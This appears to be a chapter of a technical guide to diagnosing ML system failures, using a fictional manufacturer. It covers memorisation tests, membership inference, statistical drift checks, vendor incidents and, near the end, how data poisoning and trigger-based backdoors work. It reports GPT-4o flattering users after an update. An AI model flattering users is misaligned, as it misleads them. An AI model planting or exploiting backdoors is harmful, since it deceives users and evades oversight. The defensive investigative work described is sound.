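To test whether the model has memorised a short detail such as a heating time, engineers can write the sentence with the real time and with 99 similar false ones, then rank the versions by the probability the model assigns to each. If the real time ranks first, the model may have memorised it. Neither a search nor the 37-word standard can settle the question for a detail this short.

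The error rate depends on how the real value was chosen. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the true string was picked at random from N possibilities and the model never trained on it, the chance that it ranks among the top k is at most k/N. A string picked from 100 possibilities therefore has at most a 1% chance of ranking first. That limit doesn't apply here, because Halvern's engineers chose 3 hours and 40 minutes to suit the metal, and another manufacturer may have published the same time for the same reason. A useful check is to run the same comparison on the foundation model before Halvern's fine-tuning. If the real time ranks 38th before fine-tuning and first afterwards, fine-tuning probably caused the change.

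Canaries avoid the problem because Halvern can pick them at random. Investigators measure how strongly the model prefers a canary to the strings that might have been chosen instead:

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank

Suppose Halvern adds a reference number with six random digits to the fine-tuning copy of a specification, so N is 1,000,000. If the model gives the real number the highest probability, the number's rank is 1 and its exposure is 19.9. At rank 1,000 the exposure is about 10, and at rank 500,000 it is 1, about what to expect from a model that never trained on the number. The chance that an unseen canary reaches an exposure of e or more is at most 2 to the power −e, or about 1 in 1,000 for an exposure of 10. With 20 canaries, the chance that at least one reaches 10 by luck rises to about 2%, so investigators should decide beforehand how many to test. *A Note On Interpreting Canary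 Exposure* (2023) warns that exposure is especially confusing when people combine it across several canaries, so it is better to report each one separately.

A high exposure shows that the model trained on the canary and retained a trace of it. It doesn't show that anyone can extract the canary, or that the model memorised the paragraph next to it. Noor and colleagues found that strong statistical scores didn't necessarily identify the items their models later produced. A canary that appears in an output is much better evidence. If Halvern put the canary only in the fine-tuning copy, and it isn't in the logged input, it almost certainly came from the weights.

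### Why membership inference is weak evidence

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training set. The simplest version looks for a low loss on the text, because a model usually has a lower loss on text it trained on. But a low loss may also mean the text is easy to predict, so stronger versions train many comparison models, some with the text and some without, and check which group the suspect model resembles.

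Even the strong version of the test performs modestly on language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 comparison models on up to 100 million web texts. Under normal training conditions, their test had an AUC below 0.7. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data, so guessing gives 0.5. Of the 1,000 texts the test rated most likely to be training data, 287 were not. For many individual texts, the result could change if the researchers retrained the model with the data in a different order.

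The correctly identified texts were also very hard to extract. The easiest of the 713 would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A positive result from membership inference therefore doesn't mean that the model could have produced the text in a leak.

An investigator will usually have to use a weaker membership inference test. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) points out that an auditor with a single deployed model can't train the comparison models that the best tests need. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests also often mistook examples similar to the training data for the training data itself. At Halvern, revision C of a specification could falsely test positive because the model trained on revision B.

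Zhang and colleagues make the more basic objection that an investigator can't know how often a test gives false alarms without knowing how the model would behave if it had not trained on the text. For a large commercial model, nobody outside the company can find this out, because they don't know the training set and can't afford to retrain the model. Trying the test on newer documents doesn't solve this, since they differ from older ones in their dates, topics and wording.

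This objection is weaker for Halvern's own fine-tuning. The company already knows which documents it used, so it doesn't need membership inference. It can also fine-tune the same foundation model again without the specification and everything that quotes it. If the passage becomes far less probable in several such runs, the engineers have good evidence that the model learned it from those documents. Membership inference is more useful when Halvern suspects that a vendor trained on its documents without permission, though the result would justify only asking the vendor questions, not accusing it.

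To test the furnace sentence, Halvern's engineers switch off retrieval, memory and tools, then give the assistant's model the 50 tokens that come before the sentence in the specification. Using token probabilities supplied by the vendor, they find that the probability p of the model producing the next 50 tokens is 0.002. In the foundation model, and in three versions fine-tuned without the specification and the documents that quote it, p is below one in a trillion. This confirms that the model memorised the sentence during fine-tuning. The open folder was still the cause of Tuesday's leak. The 20 clean answers were no reassurance, because at p = 0.002 there was a 96% chance that the sentence would not appear in 20 attempts. Halvern records the memorised sentence as a separate fault and keeps outside users blocked until it has repaired the model.

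### Whether the weights are controlled data

If the weights contain a controlled sentence, the file that holds them may itself be controlled data. Halvern would then have to restrict who can copy it, where its backups go and what happens to it when the contract ends.

The first reason to treat the weights as controlled is that people can get the sentence out of them. Most of the published argument comes from copyright law. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model that has memorised a substantial part of a work may be, or contain, a copy of it, even if nobody has a practical way to extract that copy. Ahmed and colleagues report that a German court similarly found in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that both the memorised text in a model and the model's outputs can infringe copyright. That ruling was under appeal when they wrote.

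A model that passes a leak test today may still leak training data after later fine-tuning. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that such fine-tuning raised the recovery of personal data from 42% to 63% in a model that had previously learned the data, but did not raise it in a matching model that had not.

On the other hand, weights are numbers that training adjusts using all of its data, and nobody can read a specification by opening the file. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues write that models do not "contain" exact copies of their training data, and that a text is memorised if suitable instructions can make the model generate it. Cooper is also an author of this paper, so the disagreement is partly about the word "contain". Nobody has managed to extract most training text from models. If any contact with controlled data made a model controlled, Halvern would have to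 restrict access to a model that had learned only the general style of its specifications. Copyright rulings are also an uncertain guide, because copyright law concerns whether somebody made a copy, while the rules on CUI restrict who may receive the information.

*AI and Federal Data Management*, by Cahoon, Flynn and colleagues, explains that the defence department's cybersecurity certification programme covers outside companies, including cloud AI services, that store, process or transmit CUI, but it doesn't discuss weights. The dispute may make little difference for the vendor that runs Halvern's assistant, because the vendor already processes CUI whenever the software retrieves a controlled passage. It matters more for copies of the weights that leave the vendor's environment, such as one on a developer's laptop or one that Halvern sends to a supplier.

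The argument for controlling the model is stronger when engineers have extracted controlled text from it, as Halvern's have. It is less clear whether to control a model that has passed its tests, because the tests can miss memorised text. The cautious policy is to protect any model fine-tuned on controlled data as strictly as the most sensitive document in the set, and to ask the contracting agency in writing whether it agrees. This may restrict the vendor less than it sounds, because many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the foundation model's weights unchanged and trains a small additional set. If Halvern's vendor does this, the restrictions can apply to the file containing those additional weights and to any model it has been merged into, and the vendor can keep using the original foundation model for other customers.

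## Confirming a sudden drop and checking ordinary causes

A sudden drop in measured performance may be chance variation in test scores, so Halvern's engineers confirm the drop before they look for a cause. They then check for ordinary causes, starting with those that are quickest to test.

### Comparing the same questions

Every week Halvern asks its assistant 500 fixed questions with checked answers. Last week it got 460 right (92%) and this week 440 (88%). The usual formula for comparing two percentages is:

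z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the average of the two scores (0.90) and n is the number of questions in each test. The drop divided by the typical size of a chance difference gives z, which is 0.04 ÷ 0.019, or about 2.1. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a drop this large a little under 2% of the time.

That formula is meant for two separate sets of questions. Halvern used the same set twice, so its engineers can compare the answers question by question:

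| | Right this week | Wrong this week |
|---|---|---|
| Right last week | 430 | 30 |
| Wrong last week | 10 | 30 |

Only 40 results changed. If the assistant were no worse than before, each of these would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. The paired test is:

z = (30 − 10) ÷ √(30 + 10) = 3.2

The chance of 30 or more heads in 40 tosses is about 0.1%, so this is much stronger evidence than the two-sample result.

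The two results differ because the two-sample formula allows for this week's questions being harder by chance. The questions were the same both times, so the formula overestimates the noise. Its variance per question is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, while the paired test uses the share of results that changed, 40 ÷ 500 = 0.08. The ratio between the two z values is the square root of 0.18 ÷ 0.08, or 1.5.

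*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts Quinn McNemar's 1947 paired test to language models and shows why engineers shouldn't simply count changed results. When the same model was run twice on about 25,000 questions, 1.3% of the results changed. Different hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%, with no significant loss of accuracy. One compressed version of the model changed 8.7% of the results but was just as accurate as the original, because about as many results went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Another changed 9.0% and was clearly worse, because more results went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

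Live results need the two-sample formula because each week's parts are different. If the classifier missed 2 of 200 defective brackets last week and 12 of 200 this week, z is about 2.7.

A statistically significant drop can still be too small to matter. Kübler and colleagues detected a loss of 0.3 percentage points, which is probably below any limit that Halvern would write into its incident definition. A test of 500 questions, however, will miss a real drop of two points about half the time if 8% of results change. More questions help, and engineers can save money by leaving out those whose results never change. In one large benchmark, Kübler and colleagues found that nearly half the questions gave the same result in ten slightly randomised runs. Removing these still left most of the questions that revealed a degraded model.

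### Checking many measures at once

If Halvern checks 20 measures a day at the 5% level, it should expect one false alarm a day (20 × 0.05). If the measures are independent, at least one will raise a false alarm on 64% of days. Engineers who see this many false alarms will soon ignore them.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of measures. Each measure then has to reach the 0.25% level, and false alarms fall to about one every 20 days. The assistant's paired result, at 0.1%, still passes, but the two-sample result doesn't.

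The correction makes small changes harder to detect, so engineers should also choose a test suited to the kind of drop they are worried about. Kübler and colleagues compare several ways to combine results across tasks. Adding up all the changed results works best when every task gets slightly worse. When only one task is affected, it is better to compare the worst task's result with simulations of how bad the worst result would be by chance.

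A collapse in accuracy on cracked brackets would barely change the overall score of Halvern's classifier. A new version might miss 20 cracks that the old one caught and catch none that the old one missed. If each of those 20 disagreements were equally likely to go either way, the chance of that result would be about one in a million. Allowing for checks on 20 groups of parts raises it to about one in 50,000.

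### Separating a step from a slope

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small departures from the baseline until they are large enough to notice. The statistician E. S. Page described the method in 1954. Each day's total is:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the day's error rate minus the baseline, in percentage points. The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from adding up, and engineers usually set it to half the shift they want to detect. They investigate when S passes a limit h. The table uses k = 2 and h = 5 and leaves out random variation.

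| Day | Sudden rise: points above baseline | Sudden rise: S | Gradual rise: points above baseline | Gradual rise: S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 10 |

S climbs in a straight line, by 2 a day, after a sudden rise and curves upwards after a gradual one. The alarm comes on day 3 for the sudden rise and day 5 for the gradual one, but the date S began to climb is more useful because engineers can look it up in the version log.

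The shape of a change in the error rate may not match its cause. If a company moves its users to a faulty version over two weeks, each user sees a sudden change, but average performance declines gradually. The shape alone also can't establish whether anyone attacked the system.

### Delayed labels and changed graders

Measuring the classifier's error rate requires inspectors' rechecks, which may take weeks. Inspectors may recheck doubtful parts first, which would make early error rates higher than final ones. Suppose they have rechecked 100 of Monday's 600 brackets by Friday and found 12 errors, while the usual error rate is 8%. If the first 100 rechecks in earlier weeks also found about 12 errors, the higher rate isn't evidence of a drop in performance.

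Engineers should therefore group results by the date the part was made, and compare Monday's brackets with earlier brackets at the same point, four days after production. Halvern can also have inspectors recheck a small random sample each day. While they wait for labels, engineers can watch the share of parts that the classifier rejects. A jump in rejections is a reason to recheck more parts, though the factory may just have made more bad ones.

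A score can also fall because the grader changed. If Halvern uses a second language model to grade the assistant's answers, that model's provider may update it. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) used dated versions of OpenAI's models as graders for experiments in April and May 2026. Anthropic and Google offered no dated versions through their interfaces, so the paper warns that their models could change without notice.

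A team can check whether the grader has changed by keeping a few hundred old answers and having the current grader mark them again. If their scores also drop four points, the grader has changed and the assistant may be fine. Human graders need the same check. Halvern can mix old photographs into a new inspector's normal work, without marking them as old, to see whether the inspector is stricter about what counts as a scratch.

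The scoring software can fail too. Kübler and colleagues left a mathematics benchmark out of their tests of one model because even the unmodified version scored close to zero. They attribute this to a mismatch in how the software read the answers.

### The order of the checks

Once engineers confirm the drop, they compare results on the fixed test with live results. If only the live results fell, the data feed and the mix of inputs are the most likely causes. If the fixed test results fell too, the model or the software that runs it has probably changed.

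This comparison works only if engineers know where the fixed test enters the system. If they load stored photographs directly into the classifier, the photographs bypass the camera and the resizing software, so a fault in either won't lower the score.

| Cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| New release or system prompt | Run the old and new versions on the same questions | Only the new version scores lower |
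| Vendor's silent model change | Repeat fixed prompts and compare the answers with saved ones | The answers change lastingly while Halvern's own software stays the same |
| Serving fault or number format | Run the same model on a reference machine | The reference machine gets normal scores |
| Broken data feed | Put saved raw inputs through the current software | The processed inputs differ from the saved versions |
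| Changed input mix | Recalculate accuracy using the old mix | Accuracy returns to the baseline |
| Mislabelled new data | Recheck labels, then retrain with corrected ones | Labels contain more errors than usual, and retraining restores accuracy |

Several causes may act together. If undoing a release recovers two of the four lost points, engineers should keep looking for the other two.

### A new release or system prompt

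Engineers start with the version log. For each recent change, including those that seem too routine to matter, they test the current version and the version from before the change on the same questions. If several changes were released together, they undo them one at a time and then in combination.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem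 together, including one that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training.

OpenAI noticed the fault soon after launch but had missed it beforehand. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched the update because the other results were positive. OpenAI doesn't report what share of traffic the update affected, although *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

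Standard scores can therefore stay level, or even improve, while a system gets worse in a way that nobody measures. If Halvern's engineers complain that the assistant has started agreeing with whatever tolerance they suggest, 500 factual questions won't show whether they're right. Halvern would need to ask both versions new questions that contain a wrong tolerance.

A year later, three changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, worse for some users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates in 2026:

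- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so the assistant became forgetful and repetitive. The company fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added length limits to the system prompt, and removed them on 20 April.

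Anthropic doesn't say what share of traffic each change affected, but it explains that the changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and the company couldn't reproduce the problems in its tests at first. The deletion bug had also passed code reviews and automated tests. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company, and finding its cause took more than a week.

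The system prompt had also passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found the fault by removing lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Halvern can do the same with its assistant's prompt. It should run these tests on the exact version its staff use, since a test version may contain other changes that hide a fault.

### A vendor's silent model change

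If Halvern's own software hasn't changed, the vendor's may have, even if the model's name is the same. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that a vendor may compress or fine-tune the model, add safety filters, rewrite prompts, change default settings or send some requests to a related model.

The most sensitive way to detect such changes from outside uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token and record these values. Because the values vary slightly between requests, they average many of them and test whether the averages have shifted. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

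Researchers monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Nobody outside the providers knew which changes were real, so the researchers set a strict limit of 12 standard deviations above a service's usual variation. Testing every service hourly at the 5% level would have produced about 227 false alarms a day. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to share details and two didn't reply.

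In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the services they could reach returned log probabilities. For the rest, they searched for prompts where two next tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, an unchanged model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one appears. They sent up to five such prompts to each of 53 services three times a day for 23 days, and found lasting changes in eight. The changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirmed that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one. The method doesn't work everywhere, since they found suitable prompts for only 78% of the 131 services they searched.

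These methods detect that something changed, but not what changed or whether the answers got worse. An alert gives Halvern reason to rerun its 500 questions and write to the vendor. The absence of an alert is weaker evidence that nothing changed if the model may have been fine-tuned with LoRA, because LoRA changes the weights much less. Chauvin and colleagues found these smaller changes difficult to detect with any of the methods they tried.

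Halvern needs a different test if it buys access through a reseller and suspects it is getting a cheaper model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses questions about obscure numerical facts that the genuine model answers consistently, even if wrongly. Another model usually makes different mistakes. The test first measures how often the genuine model's answers differ from its own earlier ones, then checks whether the suspect service's answers differ from those earlier answers more often. In trials with 16 models, it detected all 155 substitutions that might save a reseller money or trouble and raised no false alarms.

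System prompts and temperature settings can make such tests unreliable. When Fang and colleagues varied them, their method still raised no false alarms in 30 trials with the genuine model, while a rival method raised 29. In a survey of resellers, 7 of 28 services gave answers that didn't match the advertised model's. At one of them, the mismatch rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 47.9%, compared with 4.3% in a repeat test of the genuine model. Such a result is a good reason to ask the reseller for an explanation, but it doesn't establish why the answers differ.

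### Serving faults and number formats

A fault in the software that runs a model can make its answers worse even if its weights haven't changed. To test for this, engineers run the saved model on a reference machine with the original settings and compare its answers with those from the live system. They should also split the live results by server, region and time of day, because a fault may affect only some requests.

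Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults of this kind. One began on 5 August 2025, when the company's software started sending 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

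The second fault began on 25 August, when a wrong setting occasionally made models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic removed it on 2 September. The third came from a repair that engineers released at almost the same time. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit, so they could rank tokens differently and drop the most probable one. To fix this, the engineers rewrote the code and removed an older workaround, which exposed an existing compiler bug. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic does not report what share of traffic either fault affected.

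Complaints started in early August. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in the incident's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. Anthropic lists several reasons for the delay. Its tests didn't capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault also caused different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change made that day.

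An average can hide such a fault. Suppose the misrouting had cut accuracy from 92% to 67% on the requests it affected. If it affected 0.8% of traffic, overall accuracy would fall by 0.2 points, or one question in 500. If it affected 16%, overall accuracy would fall by four points, to 88%. Halvern should therefore record which server answered when it repeats its fixed questions during the day, if the vendor supplies that information.

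Quantisation, which means storing a model's weights in fewer bits, can also lower accuracy. Providers often use 8 or 4 bits per weight instead of 16 to save memory and make the model cheaper to run. Kübler and colleagues found that 4-bit storage lowered a small Llama model's accuracy by 1.7 points, while most 8-bit versions lost almost nothing. A 4-bit version of a larger Llama model scored 18%, down from 57%. It lost much less when they ran it with different serving software, which pointed to a bug in the original software rather than the compression.

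Outside tests don't reliably detect these changes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared a small model's 16-bit and 4-bit versions. About 72 queries were enough to detect a provider that used the 4-bit version for a tenth of requests when the prompt allowed a wide range of answers, but with a more predictable prompt, the signal barely exceeded the false-alarm rate. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites another study that found output-based checks unreliable when a provider compresses the model or replaces it for only some requests. Halvern should ask the vendor which number format it uses.

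*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI investigated complaints that its programming assistant Codex was getting worse and found no single large problem. The team blamed a combination of smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged.

### A broken data feed

A model gives bad answers if the software that feeds it supplies bad inputs. Typical faults include missing values, duplicate records, swapped columns and changed units. Engineers can find most of them by comparing today's inputs with the baseline on number of records, share of blanks, range of each value and size of each file.

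For a more direct test, Halvern can save some raw photographs together with the resized versions that the classifier received. Engineers resize the raw photographs with the current software and compare the results with the saved versions. If an update has changed the resizing, the images will differ. The engineers then give both sets of resized images to the classifier to see whether the difference explains the errors. For the assistant, they can check that the retrieval software still finds the right specification for each fixed question.

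A broken feed can stop a system entirely. Cloudflare explains that it uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor to its customers' websites is a bot, and that a file lists the traits the model considers. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries and doubled its size. The company's account, quoted by Willison (2025), says the larger file exceeded a limit in the software, which crashed across the network. Computer Weekly reports that engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the company's separately hosted status page happened to fail at the same time. Checking the file's size would have pointed to the feed. Halvern could hold any input file that is more than, say, 20% larger or smaller than usual until somebody has looked at it.

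### A changed input mix

Overall accuracy can fall even if the classifier performs exactly as well as before on every type of part. Suppose it is right about 94% of brackets and 84% of housings. When brackets make up 80% of the work, overall accuracy is:

0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 84% = 92%

If a new contract reduces brackets to 40%, it becomes:

0.4 × 94% + 0.6 × 84% = 88%

To test whether a change in the mix of parts caused the drop, engineers average the current accuracy for each type of part, weighting each type by its old share. If the weighted average is 92%, the change in mix explains the whole drop. If it is still 88%, the classifier has become worse on at least one type.

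Engineers can detect a changed mix before they have any labels. A common measure is the population stability index, which adds up one term for each category:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

For Halvern this is 0.28 for brackets plus 0.44 for housings, or 0.72. Many analysts treat anything above 0.25 as a large change.

The index works only for recorded categories. To find other differences, engineers can train a small model to tell last month's photographs from this week's, then test it on photographs it wasn't trained on. If it does no better than guessing, it has found no difference. If it is right 90% of the time, something visible has changed, and the photographs it identifies most easily may show what, such as a darker coating or a smear on the lens.

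Neither method shows whether the change hurts accuracy. They also miss cases where the inputs look the same but the right answers have changed. If a customer reduces the longest acceptable scratch from 2 mm to 1 mm, the photographs won't change, but the classifier will pass parts that the customer now rejects. Inspectors can test for this by relabelling old photographs under the current rules.

### Mislabelled new data

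This check comes last because it takes the most work, and it applies when the drop followed retraining. Engineers give inspectors a random sample of the new photographs without the existing labels, then count how many of the inspectors' labels differ from the existing ones. If inspectors normally disagree with 2% of labels and now disagree with 10%, the new batch is suspect.

A random sample may miss errors that affect only one kind of part. If 200 of 10,000 new labels are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain only about six of them. Engineers can find errors more efficiently by running the last good version of the classifier on the new photographs and having inspectors recheck those where it disagrees with the label. They should also compare error rates by inspector, type of part and date.

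They then retrain the classifier with the corrected labels, changing nothing else. Because training is partly random, they should run it several times with the corrected labels and several times with the original ones. If the corrected versions consistently recover the lost accuracy, the wrong labels caused the drop.

Missed defects on the bracket line have risen from 1% to 6%. The version log shows a new camera, so engineers photograph 100 brackets with the old and new cameras. The classifier gives the same result for both photos of 99 brackets, so the camera is an unlikely cause. Engineers then compare the new labels with the output of the last good version of the classifier. The two differ in 260 cases, and inspectors find that the label is wrong in 200 of these, nearly all of them cracked brackets labelled as sound. Retraining with the right labels brings missed defects back to about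 1%. This confirms that the wrong labels caused the rise, but not that anyone changed them on purpose.

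## How data poisoning changes a model

Halvern's engineers found the wrong bracket labels because the classifier had begun to miss far more defects. If somebody planted those labels, they did it carelessly. A more careful attacker can alter data so that test scores stay level and the model misbehaves only on a few chosen inputs or when it sees a secret phrase. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) sorts attacks on training data into availability poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoors. Tampering with a retrieval store or an assistant's memory can have similar effects without any training.

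| Kind | Ordinary accuracy test | What users see | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | A broad drop, if the test labels are clean | Many wrong answers on all sorts of inputs | After a retraining |
| Targeted poisoning | Little or no change | Wrong answers on one subject or type of part | After a retraining |
| Backdoor | No change | Normal behaviour until the trigger appears | At the first trigger, perhaps months after the retraining |
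| Poisoned retrieval store | No change, unless a test question retrieves the planted document | Wrong answers, often with a source cited | After a data refresh |
| Poisoned memory | No change, if tests start with an empty memory | Odd behaviour for one user or team | In the next conversation that loads the note |

### How wrong labels change a classifier

A training program can't tell a right label from a wrong one. It only lowers the loss. Suppose that 100 training photographs show cracks that look alike to Halvern's classifier, and that a share s of them have the label "sound". If the classifier gives such a photograph a probability p of being sound, its average loss is:

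loss = −s ln p − (1 − s) ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p equals s. With 40 wrong labels, the classifier learns that these cracks have a 40% chance of being sound, and it still rejects them. With 60 wrong labels, it passes them. An attacker could therefore change five labels a week for nine weeks without affecting any decisions, then cause an abrupt drop in performance within the next two retrainings. Real cracks differ from each other, so the drop would be less abrupt, but its date still does not reliably show when the tampering began.

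Now suppose that all the wrongly labelled photographs also show a small blue dot. The classifier can use the dot to tell the two groups apart, so it can learn that cracks are defects except when a blue dot is present. This learned exception is called a backdoor. It needn't reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, because the false examples no longer contradict the true ones.

### Availability poisoning

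The same calculation suggests why it is hard to ruin a whole classifier. If an attacker mislabels 20% of the photographs at random, most groups of similar photographs still have a majority of correct labels, and the classifier may keep most of its accuracy. To do general damage, the attacker must corrupt a large share of the data or concentrate on parts of it with few examples.

That makes availability poisoning the easiest kind to notice. The score on Halvern's fixed test set drops after a retraining. Engineers could still miss the poisoning if they took their test photographs from the same batch as the training photographs. The test labels would then contain the same errors, and the classifier would be marked correct when it repeated them.

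### Targeted poisoning

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely than clean models to repeat medical errors, but did as well on the usual benchmarks for medical language models.

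Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the researchers' figures for one experiment, in which 2,000 false articles about vaccines replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens. The articles cost $5 to generate and led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. Users would struggle to notice such a modest increase in models that already make many mistakes.

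The benchmarks missed the harm partly because they cover a wide field, while the false articles covered a few subjects. According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the benchmarks were two general language tests and five sets of medical questions, and the models had 1.3 or 4 billion weights. To find the harm, the researchers had to read hundreds of passages that the models wrote about the subjects of the false articles. The supplement lists plain prompts for these passages, such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment" or "risks". A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, therefore seems wrong to call the prompts adversarial, which would mean that ordinary users were safer than the result suggests.

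Targeted poisoning can also bias a model's answers to particular comparisons. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted dialogues that favoured one product over another or gave a false answer to a factual comparison, such as which of two rivers is longer. These dialogues made up 0.1% of the pre-training data. The models were still biased towards the planted answers after further training as chatbots. The attack needed no trigger, so anyone who asked about one of those comparisons could get a biased answer.

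Errors like these can look natural. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical radiology system poisoned to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. Doctors already know that care is worse for some groups, so the errors raise no alarm. The paper estimates that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning, but this is a judgement about hypothetical attacks, not a measurement of real ones. At Halvern, if a poisoned classifier missed only hairline cracks in castings from one supplier, staff might assume that those cracks were just hard to detect.

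### Backdoors

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports the largest experiment on poisoning during pre-training. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing a trigger phrase immediately followed by random gibberish. They had the models continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the output, which is higher when the text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 in perplexity meant the text was noticeably garbled.

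When the training data included 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested wrote gibberish after the trigger, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The same models wrote normally when the trigger was absent. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data didn't protect them. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. For the largest model, 0.1% of the training data would be 260 million tokens, whereas the 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000, or 0.00016%.

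Halvern is more likely to face poisoned fine-tuning data, where Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The poisoned models did about as well on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned without the poisoned examples.

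The figure of 250 documents may not apply to every model or attack. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and that the main obstacle for attackers is getting their documents into the training data.

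Zhang and colleagues tested whether poisoning survives chatbot training, using models with up to 7 billion weights. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterward, and the gibberish attack did so even when only 0.001% of the pre-training tokens were poisoned. The fourth attack, which aimed to make models comply with harmful requests, failed. Safety training does not explain this failure, because the models had never learned to give coherent answers to those requests.

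Searching the training data for the bad behaviour may find nothing. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) taught language models secret responses to secret prompts, although neither appeared in the training text. The altered text made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and benchmark scores didn't fall. The researchers designed this to let data set owners prove that somebody had trained on their data, but an attacker could use the same effect.

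A backdoor's effects can also appear long after the poisoning. Suppose Halvern's classifier learned the blue-dot rule in March, but no bracket with a blue dot reached the camera until September. The version log for September would contain nothing relevant, and going back to August's model wouldn't help because it would have the same backdoor.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

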